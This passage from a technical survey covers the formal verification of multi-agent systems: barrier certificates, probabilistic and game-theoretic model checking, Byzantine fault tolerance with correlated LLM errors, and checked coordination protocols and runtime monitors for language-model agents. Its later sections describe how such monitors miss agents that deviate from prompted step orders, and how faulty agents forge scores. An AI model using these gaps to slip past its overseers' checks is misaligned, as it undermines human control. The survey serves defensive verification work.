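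Qin and colleagues state that their method can't guarantee complete safety, because the conditions may fail in states outside the samples. They derive a statistical limit on how often this happens, but it applies only to runs that resemble the training runs, and a newly trained controller can take the machines into new situations. To reduce this problem, they repeatedly collect new samples with the latest controller.

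*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single certificate can cover a group of any size. A machine's neighbours change as the machines move, and if h jumped whenever a neighbour came within sensor range, it could suddenly go from positive to negative. The certificate must therefore ignore a neighbour at the edge of the range and let its influence grow smoothly as it comes closer. If the certificate does this, and the third condition holds in every state for every group size, then a group that starts with every machine's h at zero or above will never have a collision.

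The theorem holds for any certificate with these properties, but nobody has proved that the trained network has them. Zhang and colleagues say formally verifying this is "difficult, if not impossible". To check the requirement about the edge of the sensor range, they plotted each neighbour's weight in the network and found that it approaches zero there. The weights come from softmax, whose outputs are always positive, so even this requirement holds only approximately.

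In the car example, the cars have not collided yet at a gap of 12 metres, but they will. Earlier methods trained h to be positive in every state without a collision, a requirement that no valid certificate can meet for machines that need time to stop. GCBF+ solves this problem by simulating the current controller for a number of steps, 32 in most of the tests, and labelling a state safe only if no collision follows.

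Zhang and colleagues also trained with 8 machines and simulated up to 1,024. Over 80% of the machines in the largest groups went the whole run without a collision, so as many as 200 may have had one. This measure is stricter than Qin and colleagues' because a single collision makes a machine count as unsafe for the entire run. With more space, over 98% of 1,024 machines reached their goals without colliding, even among 128 obstacles. In the most crowded tests, more machines blocked each other and never reached their goals, which a certificate against collisions does not prevent.

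In tests with real drones, up to eight small quadrotors swapped places in the air, and six drones repeated the manoeuvre 32 times without a collision. This is encouraging, but at 95% confidence, collisions could still occur in up to 9% of trials.

A certificate with a mathematical proof of safety can still fail in simulation. Zhang and colleagues tested a hand-written certificate from earlier research that came with such a proof, and its safety rate was slightly below 100%. They suspect this is because the proof assumes that the controller reacts continuously, while the simulator updated it every 0.03 seconds.

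Certificates can also address stability, meaning that a system settles at its target. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) trains a separate function for each part of a large network and combines them into a certificate for the whole. Its conclusion calls the trained functions "candidate" certificates, because the method learns them from finitely many samples and does not verify them. Transferring them to other networks requires strong symmetry between the parts.

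Simulating more runs would not turn any of these certificates into a proof. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of search for violations falsification, as distinct from verification.

### Certificates checked in every state

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, added the missing check. They give each machine a barrier certificate hᵢ against collisions and a second function Vᵢ, which is zero at the machine's goal and positive everywhere else. If every Vᵢ shrinks towards zero, all the machines reach their goals. The method trains and verifies in a loop:

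1. Train the controllers and both kinds of certificate on sampled states.
2. Use the verifier Marabou to search the whole operating range for a state that violates a condition.
3. If Marabou finds one, add it to the training data along with 20 slightly altered copies, and train again.
4. Stop when Marabou finds no more violations.

Each of Marabou's queries contains the controller of only one machine, which keeps the queries small.

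Marabou can't work with continuous motion directly, so Zhou and colleagues give it a model that moves in time steps and replace the equations of motion with a neural network that approximates them. Both changes introduce errors, so each condition has to hold with a safety margin, which grows with the length of the time step and the largest difference between the network and the real equations. They measured that difference only on a grid of states, and it could be larger between grid points, so the guarantee has a small gap. They leave delays and outside disturbances such as wind to future work.

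In their tests on platoons, training and verification took 37 minutes for three vehicles and two hours for six. With 30 or 300 vehicles, the program timed out. For the small platoon, the certified controller's error in keeping to the desired speed was 12% larger than the original's, and the average time to collision rose from 27.4 to 27.9 seconds.

For the longer platoons, the researchers reuse the certificates from the three-vehicle platoon, which takes no extra time. They justify this with a theorem about systems with matching structure. As printed, the theorem requires a map that sends each vehicle in the new system to a different vehicle in the verified one, and no such map exists from 300 vehicles to three. The theorem can therefore transfer certificates only to platoons of the same size or smaller.

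For collisions, this is probably easy to repair. Each barrier condition involves only one vehicle and its neighbours, so it should still hold if every vehicle in the long platoon has the same kind of neighbourhood as some vehicle in the short one. Reaching the goal is harder to transfer. Suppose two neighbouring vehicles satisfy:

dV₁/dt ≤ −2V₁ + 1.2V₂

dV₂/dt ≤ 1.2V₁ − 2V₂

Each function shrinks on its own, but more slowly when the neighbouring vehicle is far from its goal. Adding the two lines shows that V₁ + V₂ shrinks at a rate of at least 0.8 times its own size, so both vehicles reach their goals. In a longer row, the vehicles in the middle have two neighbours, whose combined weight of 2.4 is greater than 2. In general, a row passes the test if all the eigenvalues of its table of weights have negative real parts. With these numbers, a row of four vehicles passes and a row of five fails.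 The five vehicles might still reach their goals, but the certificate would no longer prove it. A row can't fail the test this way if each vehicle reacts only to those ahead of it, so a platoon with that design could be extended safely.

### A backup for machines without a full proof

When a proof covers only some states, Zheng and colleagues recommend a Simplex architecture, in which a verified but less capable controller takes over from the learned one if a monitor detects danger. ReBAR's polygon or a verified certificate could serve as the monitor.

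With several machines, one machine's backup controller can cause a collision when it takes over. The standard backup for a car is an emergency stop, but the certificate in the car example is valid only if the car in front does not brake. If the leader's monitor triggers a full stop, the follower may be too close to stop in time, even though it has met the conditions of its own certificate. Each machine's certificate therefore has to account for the backup actions of the machines around it, which usually means keeping larger gaps.

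## What if nodes behave randomly, compete or fail?

Besides switching to a backup controller without warning, nodes can act at random, pursue competing goals or send false messages. Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a failure is, game-solving methods show what a node can achieve against its rivals, and fault-tolerant protocols guarantee agreement if few enough nodes are faulty. Probabilistic model checking and game-solving methods have so far handled only small models. Fault-tolerant protocols need a limit on the number of faulty nodes, which is hard to justify when the nodes are language models that tend to make the same mistakes.

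### The probability of a failure

Suppose the original two senders, which both start at 4, each update with probability ½ at every step, independently of each other and with fresh messages. If exactly one updates, the total settles at 10 for good. If both update, it reaches 12. If neither does, nothing changes. The probability p that the link is ever overloaded therefore satisfies:

p = ¼ + ¼p

The first ¼ is the chance that both update, and the second is the chance that neither does, in which case the senders try again. The solution is p = 1/3.

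This system is a Markov chain, which means the current state alone determines the probability of each next state. A probabilistic model checker builds an equation like this one for every state and solves them together.

The answer depends heavily on whether the senders update independently. If both run on the same timer, each still updates half the time, but they always update together. The equation becomes p = ½ + ½p, so p = 1 and an overload is certain.

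For trained agents, a program has to build the chain first. Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, does this for agents that take turns:

1. Write the environment as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to several possible next states with known probabilities. Add a variable that records whose turn it is.
2. Run the network of the agent whose turn it is, to get its action in the current state.
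3. Add only the states that this action can lead to, and repeat step 2 from each of them.
4. When no new states appear, the result is a Markov chain. The model checker Storm then computes the probability of a property written in probabilistic CTL.

The method extends COOL-MC, a tool that Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, built to connect Storm with trained policies. It runs each network as an ordinary program and needs no constraints for the neurons, so the size of the network matters much less than the number of states. These are some of the results:

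| Game | Event | Probability | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents collect coins on a 4 × 4 grid | Two agents collide | 0.36 | 199 | 47 s |
| Pokémon battle, 5 hit points each | First player wins | 0.34 | 213 | 14 s |
| Pokémon battle, 20 hit points | First player uses its healing item | 0.65 | 6,720 | 401 s |
| Full Pokémon battle, 100 hit points | First player wins | no answer | – | over 24 h |

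A collision probability of 36% is terrible, but Gross was not trying to train good agents. The figure accounts for every possible run of the model, unlike a failure rate from test games.

Checking only the actions the networks choose saves a lot of computation. For the battle with 20 hit points, a conventional model checker that considers every action ran out of memory on a model with 31.5 million states.

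Gross also checked a gambling game with 100 agents, but its chain has only 100 states and 100 transitions, so each state has one successor and nothing is random. If each of 30 nodes could independently be working or stopped, the chain would need 2³⁰ states, about a billion. Messages add states too. The two senders have four possible pairs of rates, but up to 16 states if each also stores the last rate it received.

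The method assumes that every agent sees the full current state, and it replaces a random policy with one that always takes the most probable action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) shows how to verify a single random policy without this replacement, provided that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces the system with a finite Markov decision process. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the idea to random policies and gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

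The result is then a lower and an upper bound on a probability. For example, if each sender's chance of updating can be anywhere from 10% to 50% and can change from step to step, the probability of an overload is between 5.3% and 33.3%. These bounds are enough to prove that the system meets a requirement of "at most 40%", but not to decide whether it meets "at most 20%". To decide that, the verifier needs a finer model with narrower ranges.

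### What a node can force

Probabilities are little use when a rival node chooses its actions deliberately. For this case, alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express the claim that a group of nodes can force an outcome whatever the others do. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) applies a bounded version of ATL to agents built like those in the guard colony, with a neural network for perception and a programmed rule for actions.

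Their main example has two aircraft, each with its own VerticalCAS advisory system. One property is that the first pilot has a strategy that puts the aircraft more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds. To refute this for k = 1, a solver looks for a starting state in which the second pilot can reply to every action of the first in a way that leaves the aircraft no more than 100 feet apart vertically. The solver's MILP contains a copy of the system for each of the first pilot's actions, and binary variables choose the second pilot's replies. Each further second multiplies the number of copies.

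The problem is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME, the same bounds as for bounded CTL. The lower bound carries over because bounded CTL is a special case, in which the group contains either every agent or none. The upper bound holds because the MILP is at most exponentially large, and checking proposed values for its binary variables takes time polynomial in the MILP's size. Whether the problem is PSPACE-complete was left open.

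In the tests, the aircraft started less than 100 feet apart vertically, with one descending and the other climbing, and each pilot had at most two actions per second. From two of the four starting heights, solving one large MILP settled the property for five seconds of flight in under 10 seconds of computing. From the other two, it took 5 to 17 minutes to settle three seconds of flight, and an hour was not enough for four seconds. Splitting the problem into separate programs was sometimes faster but never settled more than three seconds of flight.

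Lomuscio, one of the method's inventors, later co-wrote *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025). He and his colleagues write that solver-based methods like this one have serious scalability problems and are often impractical. They use over-approximation instead, though for a different problem that involves no strategies.

### Rivals that are not enemies

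ATL treats everyone outside the group as an opponent, which is often too pessimistic. Suppose two selfish senders each choose a rate of 4 or 6. Each delivers all its data if their combined rate is at most 10, and nothing if it is higher. A sender that plans for the worst case chooses 4, which guarantees that it delivers at a rate of 4.

But (6,4) and (4,6) are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither sender can gain by changing only its own rate. In a third equilibrium, each sender chooses 6 with probability 1/3. Each then delivers 4 on average, and one attempt in nine overloads the link.

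A shared signal works better. If a coin toss decides which sender uses 6 and which uses 4, both do best by following the result. They deliver 5 each on average and never overload the link. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) introduced games in which agents perceive through neural networks, act at the same time and face chance events. It covers only the case in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022), by Yan, Santos, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, added Nash and correlated equilibria.

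They tested this on the same two aircraft. Each pilot now has a level of trust in the advisory system, which rises or falls partly by chance, and rewards that depend on safety, trust and fuel. The table shows how the model grows with the time left before the aircraft meet horizontally:

| Time left | States, no chance events | States, chance for both pilots | Time to build the model with chance | Vertical separation reached |
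|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 100 | 251 | 0.1 s | 82 ft |
| 3 s | 836 | 3,174 | 4.4 s | 123 ft |
| 4 s | 6,997 | 36,639 | 1,497 s | 199 ft |

In a simpler version where the only reward is vertical separation, the equilibrium strategies reached a safe distance sooner than the worst-case ones. This makes sense because both pilots want to avoid a crash.

As in Gross's method, the program runs the networks on each state it reaches, so it needs no MILP for the neurons. But the result covers only one exact starting state, whereas each ATL proof covers a four-foot range of starting heights. The guarantee also holds only if both pilots follow the computed strategies. In an equilibrium, neither pilot can gain by deviating alone, but a pilot who is confused or has other goals may deviate anyway.

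Finding a good equilibrium is harder than finding any equilibrium. The usual method works backwards from the last step and picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff at each step, but the overall result can be poor. In one example, the last step has two equilibria. One gives the first agent 0 and the second agent 8, and the other gives them 5 and 2. The method picks the one with the larger total, so the first agent would get 0 by reaching that step. It therefore takes another route, which gives it 1 and may cause the second agent a large loss. Yan and colleagues avoid some of these failures by repeatedly improving the choices along one path while keeping the rest fixed.

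These games assume that every agent knows the full state. In *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) allow one of two agents to have only partial information. In their example, a car approaches a crossing, and a neural network classifies a pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The pedestrian knows everything, including the network's output, so the analysis is worst-case for the car.

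A ReLU classifier divides possible positions into a finite number of flat-sided regions, so the algorithm can work with regions instead of individual points. It computes lower and upper bounds on the car's expected reward, which includes a penalty for a collision. The classifier takes two successive positions of the pedestrian as input, not camera images, so the analysis assumes that something else has already found the pedestrian.

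### How many faulty nodes can a system tolerate?

In 1980, Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that reaching agreement despite f Byzantine nodes requires at least 3f + 1 nodes in total if messages are unsigned. A system therefore needs at least four nodes to tolerate one Byzantine node, and at least seven to tolerate two.

Three nodes can't guarantee agreement if even one is faulty. Suppose node A sends B and C the rate to use, and healthy nodes must use the rate A sends them if A is healthy. B receives 4 from A, but C reports receiving 6. Either A sent two rates or C's report is false, and B can't determine which. B has to use 4 in case A is healthy. If A did send 6 to C, C has to use 6 for the same reason, so two healthy nodes disagree.

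A fourth node, D, solves this. B, C and D send each other the value they received from A, and each uses the majority of the three values. If A is faulty and sent 4, 6 and 4, all three use 4. If A works correctly and C sends false values, B and D still each have two correct values out of three. If nodes sign their messages with signatures that can't be forged, C can't fake a value from A. If messages also arrive within a known time, fewer nodes are enough.

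The guarantee holds whatever the faulty nodes do, as long as at most f nodes are faulty and all the others follow the protocol exactly.

Language models may not follow a protocol exactly. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could agree on a number. Each agent started with its own number between 0 and 50 and could change it after reading the others' proposals. A run succeeded if all the honest agents agreed on one of their starting numbers within 50 rounds.

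Only 41.6% of 600 runs with no faulty agents succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Even a warning that malicious agents might be present cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones made agreement rarer. Most failures were timeouts rather than agreement on a wrong number, so failures violated liveness more often than safety.

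These are measurements of two small models, and today's best models would probably do much better. The malicious agents also followed only one strategy and had to send the same message to everyone, so they could not use node A's trick.

If no agents are faulty, a one-line program solves the task in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. It is therefore safer to let ordinary code run the protocol and use the language model only to choose a proposal. The classical theorem then applies to the agreement, although the nodes can still agree on a bad proposal.

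Two other experiments look at the quality of the answer:

- *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) uses up to nine agents to write answers and other models to score them. Its faulty writers insert advertisements or change numbers, and its faulty scorers give these answers 100 and honest ones 0.
- *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) treats weaker models as faulty and measures whether six rounds of discussion make the agents more accurate.

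Both test particular kinds of fault, but a proof has to cover every kind. Part of such a system can still be proved correct. Suppose three honest scorers give a good answer 80 and a bad one 30, while two faulty scorers give the good answer 0 and the bad one 100. The bad answer has the higher mean, 58 to 48, but the good one has the higher median, 80 to 30. If fewer than half the scorers are faulty, the median lies within the range of the honest scores, whatever the faulty scorers do.

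### When nodes fail together

To use the 3f + 1 rule against wrong answers, a designer can count every node that proposes a wrong answer as faulty. Seven nodes can then tolerate two wrong ones. If each node is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of three or more wrong nodes depends on how their errors are related:

| How the errors are related | Three or more of seven wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent | 2.6% |
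| Correlation of 0.39 between each pair (beta-binomial model) | 11% |
| All seven always err together | 10% |
| Errors always come in groups of exactly three | 23% |

A moderate correlation between node errors can be as bad as a perfect one. Adding nodes helps if errors are independent. Ten nodes can tolerate three wrong ones, and if each node errs 10% of the time, more than three are wrong only 1.3% of the time. If all nodes err together, the system exceeds its limit 10% of the time, however many nodes it has.

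The correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas we would expect less than one such item if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent votes. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors are disagreements on questions that also divide humans.

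Different language models often make the same mistakes, and using better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

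Choosing models from different families helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim, where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The paper used two methods of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one of them, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, choosing them from different families would therefore reduce the rate of shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%, compared with 1% for independent models. In the paper's data, the rate of shared errors fell slightly with one method and rose slightly with the other.

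Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often more than two nodes fail at once. Suppose three nodes are each wrong half the time, and each pair is uncorrelated. These conditions hold if either exactly one node or all three are wrong, with the four possible combinations equally likely. All three then fail together a quarter of the time. The conditions also hold if either none or exactly two are wrong, again with four equally likely combinations, but then all three never fail together.

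*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a set of maths problems. All 67 got the same 5.2% of problems wrong, about 2.5 times the share predicted from their pairwise correlations. That is only 17 problems, so the true rate is uncertain, but a fault limit based on pairwise correlations would probably be too optimistic.

These studies measured particular tasks, and results could differ on others. Gorbett and colleagues do offer one guarantee that doesn't depend on knowing the correct answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept only the false claim, so it can show that a fault limit is too low but not that it is high enough.

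A cautious designer could treat all copies of one model as a single node. Under that assumption, seven copies can tolerate crashes and hacked machines, but not errors in the model itself.

### Corrupted messages

A faulty node can do harm even without a vote, by misleading nodes that trust its messages. The original senders are vulnerable to this because one of them can announce 0 and then send at full speed.

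The modified senders, which use ReLU(5 − m/2), still meet their contract when they receive such false messages, because the proof covers false messages as well as true ones. But the contract limits only the honest sender, so a faulty sender can still use 20 itself.

Such a contract is harder to find for a network that has to use its messages in complicated ways. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) addresses certified defences for teams trained by reinforcement learning. A certified defence comes with a proof that corrupted messages can have only a limited effect, whatever they contain.

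A node can get such a certificate by running its policy on many small subsets of its messages and taking a vote. Suppose it receives ten messages, of which at most two are corrupted, and runs its policy on each of the 45 pairs. At least 28 pairs contain only uncorrupted messages, so corruption can affect at most 17 votes. If "turn left" wins by 40 votes to 5, switching 17 of its votes to other actions would still leave it ahead by 23 to 22. The node is therefore certain to choose the action it would have chosen if no message had been corrupted.

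Each run of the policy sees only two messages, so the node may make worse decisions than one that uses all ten. The certificate shows only that the corrupted messages did not change the decision, not that turning left is safe. It also needs a limit on the number of corrupted messages, just as agreement needs a limit on the number of faulty nodes. If three of the ten messages are corrupted, for example because three nodes share a flaw, they can affect 24 of the 45 votes, and a result of 40 to 5 is no longer enough to certify the decision.

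## How can a system of language models be verified?

Language models are far too large for the tools that verify neural networks, so researchers verify the software around them. They treat each model as a nondeterministic node, which may make any choice the protocol permits, and prove that the system stays safe whatever the model chooses. Such a proof holds for any model as long as something restricts it to the permitted choices, but it can't show that those choices are good.

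### A model that may choose anything

Suppose two language models now set the rates of the two senders. Each can request any whole-number rate from 0 to 10 at any time. A small program handles the requests one by one. It grants a request if the new total would be at most 10, and otherwise leaves the rate unchanged.

There are 66 pairs of rates with a total of at most 10, and every request either leads from one of these pairs to another or changes nothing. The set of 66 pairs is therefore an invariant, and the total never exceeds 10. As with the earlier cap of 5 per sender, the proof doesn't depend on what the models compute. But this program wastes less capacity than that cap, because one sender can use 8 while the other uses 2.

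The proof still allows both models to request 0 forever. To rule that out, we would need to know something about how the models choose. A checker may also report a spurious counterexample, one that depends on a choice the model would never make.

*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) describes the model as a "non-deterministic oracle" inside a finite-state machine. The machine's states represent externally observable conditions, such as "waiting for a person" or "tool called", and the model's answer determines the next transition.

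### From a task description to a checked protocol

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, apply this idea to agents that share locks and exchange messages. A language model designs the protocol, and a model checker looks for its mistakes:

1. A person describes the task in ordinary language.
2. A language model lists the agents, the locks and the message channels, with the labels that each channel may carry. Ordinary software rejects obvious errors, such as a channel to an agent that doesn't exist.
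3. The model writes a process for each agent in PlusCal, a notation close to ordinary program code. Where an agent has to use its judgement, for example to approve a draft or request changes, the code contains an "either/or" with both options.
4. A translator turns the PlusCal into TLA+, a specification language for concurrent systems. The model checker TLC then searches every order of events and every either/or branch.
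5. If TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the counterexample and rewrites the processes. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until TLC finds nothing.
6. Software copies each agent's process into its system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent receives. While the agents work, a monitor checks their lock and message operations.

TLC checks mainly that no two agents hold the same lock, that the agents never deadlock, that no lock remains held at the end, and that no message remains unread. Each channel can hold only a few messages, three by default, which keeps the search finite. TLC reports any run that exceeds this limit as a violation instead of ignoring it.

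### A deadlock and its repair

As a small example, a writer and a tester share a program file and a test file, each with its own lock:

Writer: lock the program, lock the tests, edit both, release both.

Tester: lock the tests and run them. Then either release the tests and stop, or lock the program, fix it and release both.

TLC would find this counterexample:

1. The writer locks the program.
2. The tester locks the tests.
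3. The tester decides to fix the program.

The writer now waits for the tests and the tester waits for the program, so neither can continue. If we count each lock, decision and release as one step, the system has 16 reachable states, and only this one is a deadlock. Ordinary testing could easily miss it if the tester rarely found anything to fix.

The repair applies the numbering rule from the first section by making the tester lock the program before the tests, as the writer does. The repaired system has 14 reachable states, and in each, either some agent can act or both have finished. However, the tester now locks the program even when nothing needs fixing, so the writer waits more often.

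Another repair would let the tester release the tests before it locks the program. That also prevents the deadlock, but the writer might change the tests in between, and the tester would then act on stale results. TLC would accept this version, because none of the properties it checks concern the contents of the files.

In the experiments by Xia and colleagues, the language model passed all nine lock-only tasks at the first attempt, including the classic puzzle of seven philosophers who share seven forks. The failures came in tasks that combined messages with retries or branching. In one task, seven agents wrote a survey paper. The data analyst stopped after serving each researcher once. The reviewer then sent one researcher back for revisions, and that researcher asked the analyst for new figures but got no reply, so the researcher, the reviewer and the editor all waited forever. TLC's counterexample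 had 97 steps. In the repaired version, the analyst continues until every researcher has finished.

### How well the protocols worked

Claude Opus 4.6 designed protocols for the benchmark's 48 tasks, which had three to seven agents each. All 48 protocols eventually passed TLC, 30 (62.5%) of them on the first attempt, and none needed more than four repairs. For the 16 hardest tasks, only four protocols passed on the first attempt. Stronger models have appeared since and would probably need fewer repairs.

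Some of these proofs cover less than the original task. Five of the 29 repair attempts followed a search that had run out of time, and these repairs lowered the limit on messages or simplified how agents retry after a failure so that the search could finish. When the researchers later rechecked five of the hardest tasks, the check for one, about a factory, did not finish within five minutes even at the default limit.

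The researchers then had GPT-5 mini and the weaker GPT-5 nano carry out the tasks, in 3,456 runs. These are the results for GPT-5 mini. In a livelock, the agents keep acting without making progress.

| How the agents coordinated | Runs that met every objective | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the prompts, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified protocol in the prompts, without checks on locks and channels | 69.7% | 21.1% |
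| A mediator program performed all lock and message operations | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room, with no locks or channels | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks but completed far fewer tasks than the monitor. When a tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator had no way to adapt, whereas agents with more freedom could try something else. Strict control was more useful with the weaker model. When the researchers switched to GPT-5 nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points with the monitor or the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points without either.

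The systems in the first three rows all used verified protocols, so this comparison doesn't show what model checking contributed. A separate test of 270 runs compared verified protocols with versions that had failed TLC, on 15 tasks and with the same monitor. Verification reduced the rate of deadlock or livelock from 31.1% to 14.1% and raised average completion from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was largest when the researchers made some tools fail on purpose.

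In one task of this test, the unverified protocol required a developer to hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and another agent to hold the build server while waiting for the repository. TLC had found that this could cause a deadlock, but none of the nine test runs deadlocked.

Designing a verified team cost about $4.33 and took ten minutes per task. Each run then cost about $0.19 and took 93 seconds, whereas a single agent that did all the work cost $0.10 and took about 304 seconds. The design cost is worth paying mainly for tasks that people repeat.

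### Why failures remain

TLC proved that the protocols can't deadlock, but 8.8% of the monitored runs still ended in deadlock or livelock. The monitor checks only whether an operation uses a declared lock, or a declared channel with a valid label. It doesn't check the order of operations. In the example, the tester's prompt says to lock the program first, but a language model may lock the tests first. The monitor accepts this because the tests are a declared lock, so the deadlock becomes possible again.

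Xia and colleagues suggest recording each agent's position in its process, so that software can reject a step taken out of order. A simpler check is enough for the two locks. The lock software can refuse the program lock to any agent that already holds the test lock, which prevents a circular wait even if a model doesn't follow its prompt.

A model could still keep a lock and never release it. The researchers don't check that tasks eventually finish, because many correct protocols allow endless loops, such as a reviewer repeatedly rejecting drafts for good reasons. A designer who needs a guarantee could pass the draft to a person after five rejections, which limits the number of rounds but may end the process before the draft is good enough. To prove that the whole task finishes, the designer would also need time limits for agents that stop responding.

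TraceFix also doesn't verify the quality of the work. A reviewer that approves everything without reading it can satisfy every property that TLC checks.

### Programs that cannot deadlock

A designer can use a language in which deadlocks can't occur instead of searching for them. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents one such language, ZipperGen. The designer writes one global program that describes what all the agents do together, and software derives a separate program for each agent, an approach called choreographic programming.

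A global program consists of messages, local actions, "if" statements and loops. A local action can be a call to a language model, a tool or a person, and its result can be any value of the declared type. Each "if" and each loop has an owner, the agent that decides which branch to take or whether to repeat the loop.

In the paper's example, a planner writes a plan and decides whether a person should review it. If so, the reviewer sends a critique to an orchestrator. In either case, an executor carries out the plan and sends the result to the orchestrator, which combines everything it has received. If the result arrives first, the orchestrator can't determine whether to finish or wait for a critique, because the decision about review is available only to the planner. The derived programs solve this by having the planner send its decision to the orchestrator in an extra message.

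Some extra messages are unavoidable. If agent A tosses a coin before each round and continues only on heads, and agent B must do the same number of rounds, B can't determine when to stop without a message from A.

Bollig and colleagues proved that the derived programs never deadlock, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean 4. Each message in the global program becomes a "send" in one agent's program and a matching "receive" in another's, so no agent waits for a message that no other agent will send. The proof uses induction on the structure of the program, so it doesn't require searching through the system's states. It assumes that each local action returns a value of the right type. If a call to a language model never returns, the agents that depend on it will wait indefinitely.

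This approach also works if a language model plans the workflow while the system is running. The planner writes only the global program. If that program's syntax and types are valid, the programs derived from it can't deadlock. The designer can also require a person's approval before a particular tool call, and the derived programs preserve that order.

The language has no locks or shared data, so two agents whose local actions edit the same file can overwrite each other's work, even though their messages are perfectly coordinated. Its loops can also run forever.

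Session types, a related method, describe the permitted conversation on a channel, such as "send an integer, receive a yes or no, end". With more than two agents, software derives each agent's type from a description of the whole conversation. In the standard version, this fails if an agent would have to act differently depending on a decision it isn't told about. ZipperGen avoids the problem by sending the decision to every agent that needs it, which requires more messages.

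*Concordat* (2026) combines session types with control over which tools the model can use at each turn. It derives the protocol from the code that defines an agent. In the example of the two locks, the tester would have no tool for locking the tests until it held the program, so the order of steps would no longer depend on the model following its prompt. *Concordat* also checks that an agent that extends another still follows the original agent's protocol.

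### Checking workflow graphs

Many developers already describe their agents' work as a graph, in which the nodes are steps such as a model call, a tool call or a human review, and the edges show which step can follow. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs automatically from the popular frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK, so the developer doesn't have to write a separate formal model in a language like TLA+.

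Their tool runs six checks on the graph, including checks for steps with no way forward and loops with no way out. It can also check rules about order, such as "human review must follow every email draft". It turns the rule into a small automaton that records how much of the rule a run has satisfied, then explores every combination of graph step and automaton state. It assumes that a run may take any branch, which again treats the model as nondeterministic.

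The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 steps. The realistic workflows had only 5 to 12 steps, so speed isn't a problem at present. The tool found structural defects in 5 of 18 workflows, but the researchers had written these workflows themselves and included defects on purpose, so this result doesn't measure how common such defects are in practice.

The extracted graph can also be wrong. In LangGraph workflows, the tool recognises a human review by the word "human" in the step's name. If a developer calls the review "manager_approval", the tool treats it as a language-model step. A language-model step called "humanize_text" would presumably count as a human review, which is the more dangerous error.

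Rules can be wrong as well. One of the paper's sample policies should ensure that someone approves each deployment, but its formula, deploy → F approve, requires approval after the deployment, so a workflow could deploy before anyone has approved. The right formula would forbid deployment until someone has approved it.

A path through the graph also visits one step at a time, so this kind of check can't find problems that arise only when two agents act at once. For example, the writer and the tester can deadlock, but they would still pass all the structural checks if each had a way to finish.

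### Checking agents while they run

A runtime monitor checks actions as they happen, so it can handle agents that plan along the way, as most agents do. But it checks only one run, up to the present.

Fang uses 23 templates for temporal-logic rules, both in a fast monitor that checks events while the agent runs and in a slower analysis of the record afterwards. In a test with 15 artificial scenarios, the slower analysis gave the right verdict in 13 and a simpler method in 12. Checking a finished run against a formula is an exact calculation, so the two errors probably came from the formulas or from the way the system recorded events. The paper describes its method as model checking, but analysis of a finished run doesn't cover the other choices the model could have made.

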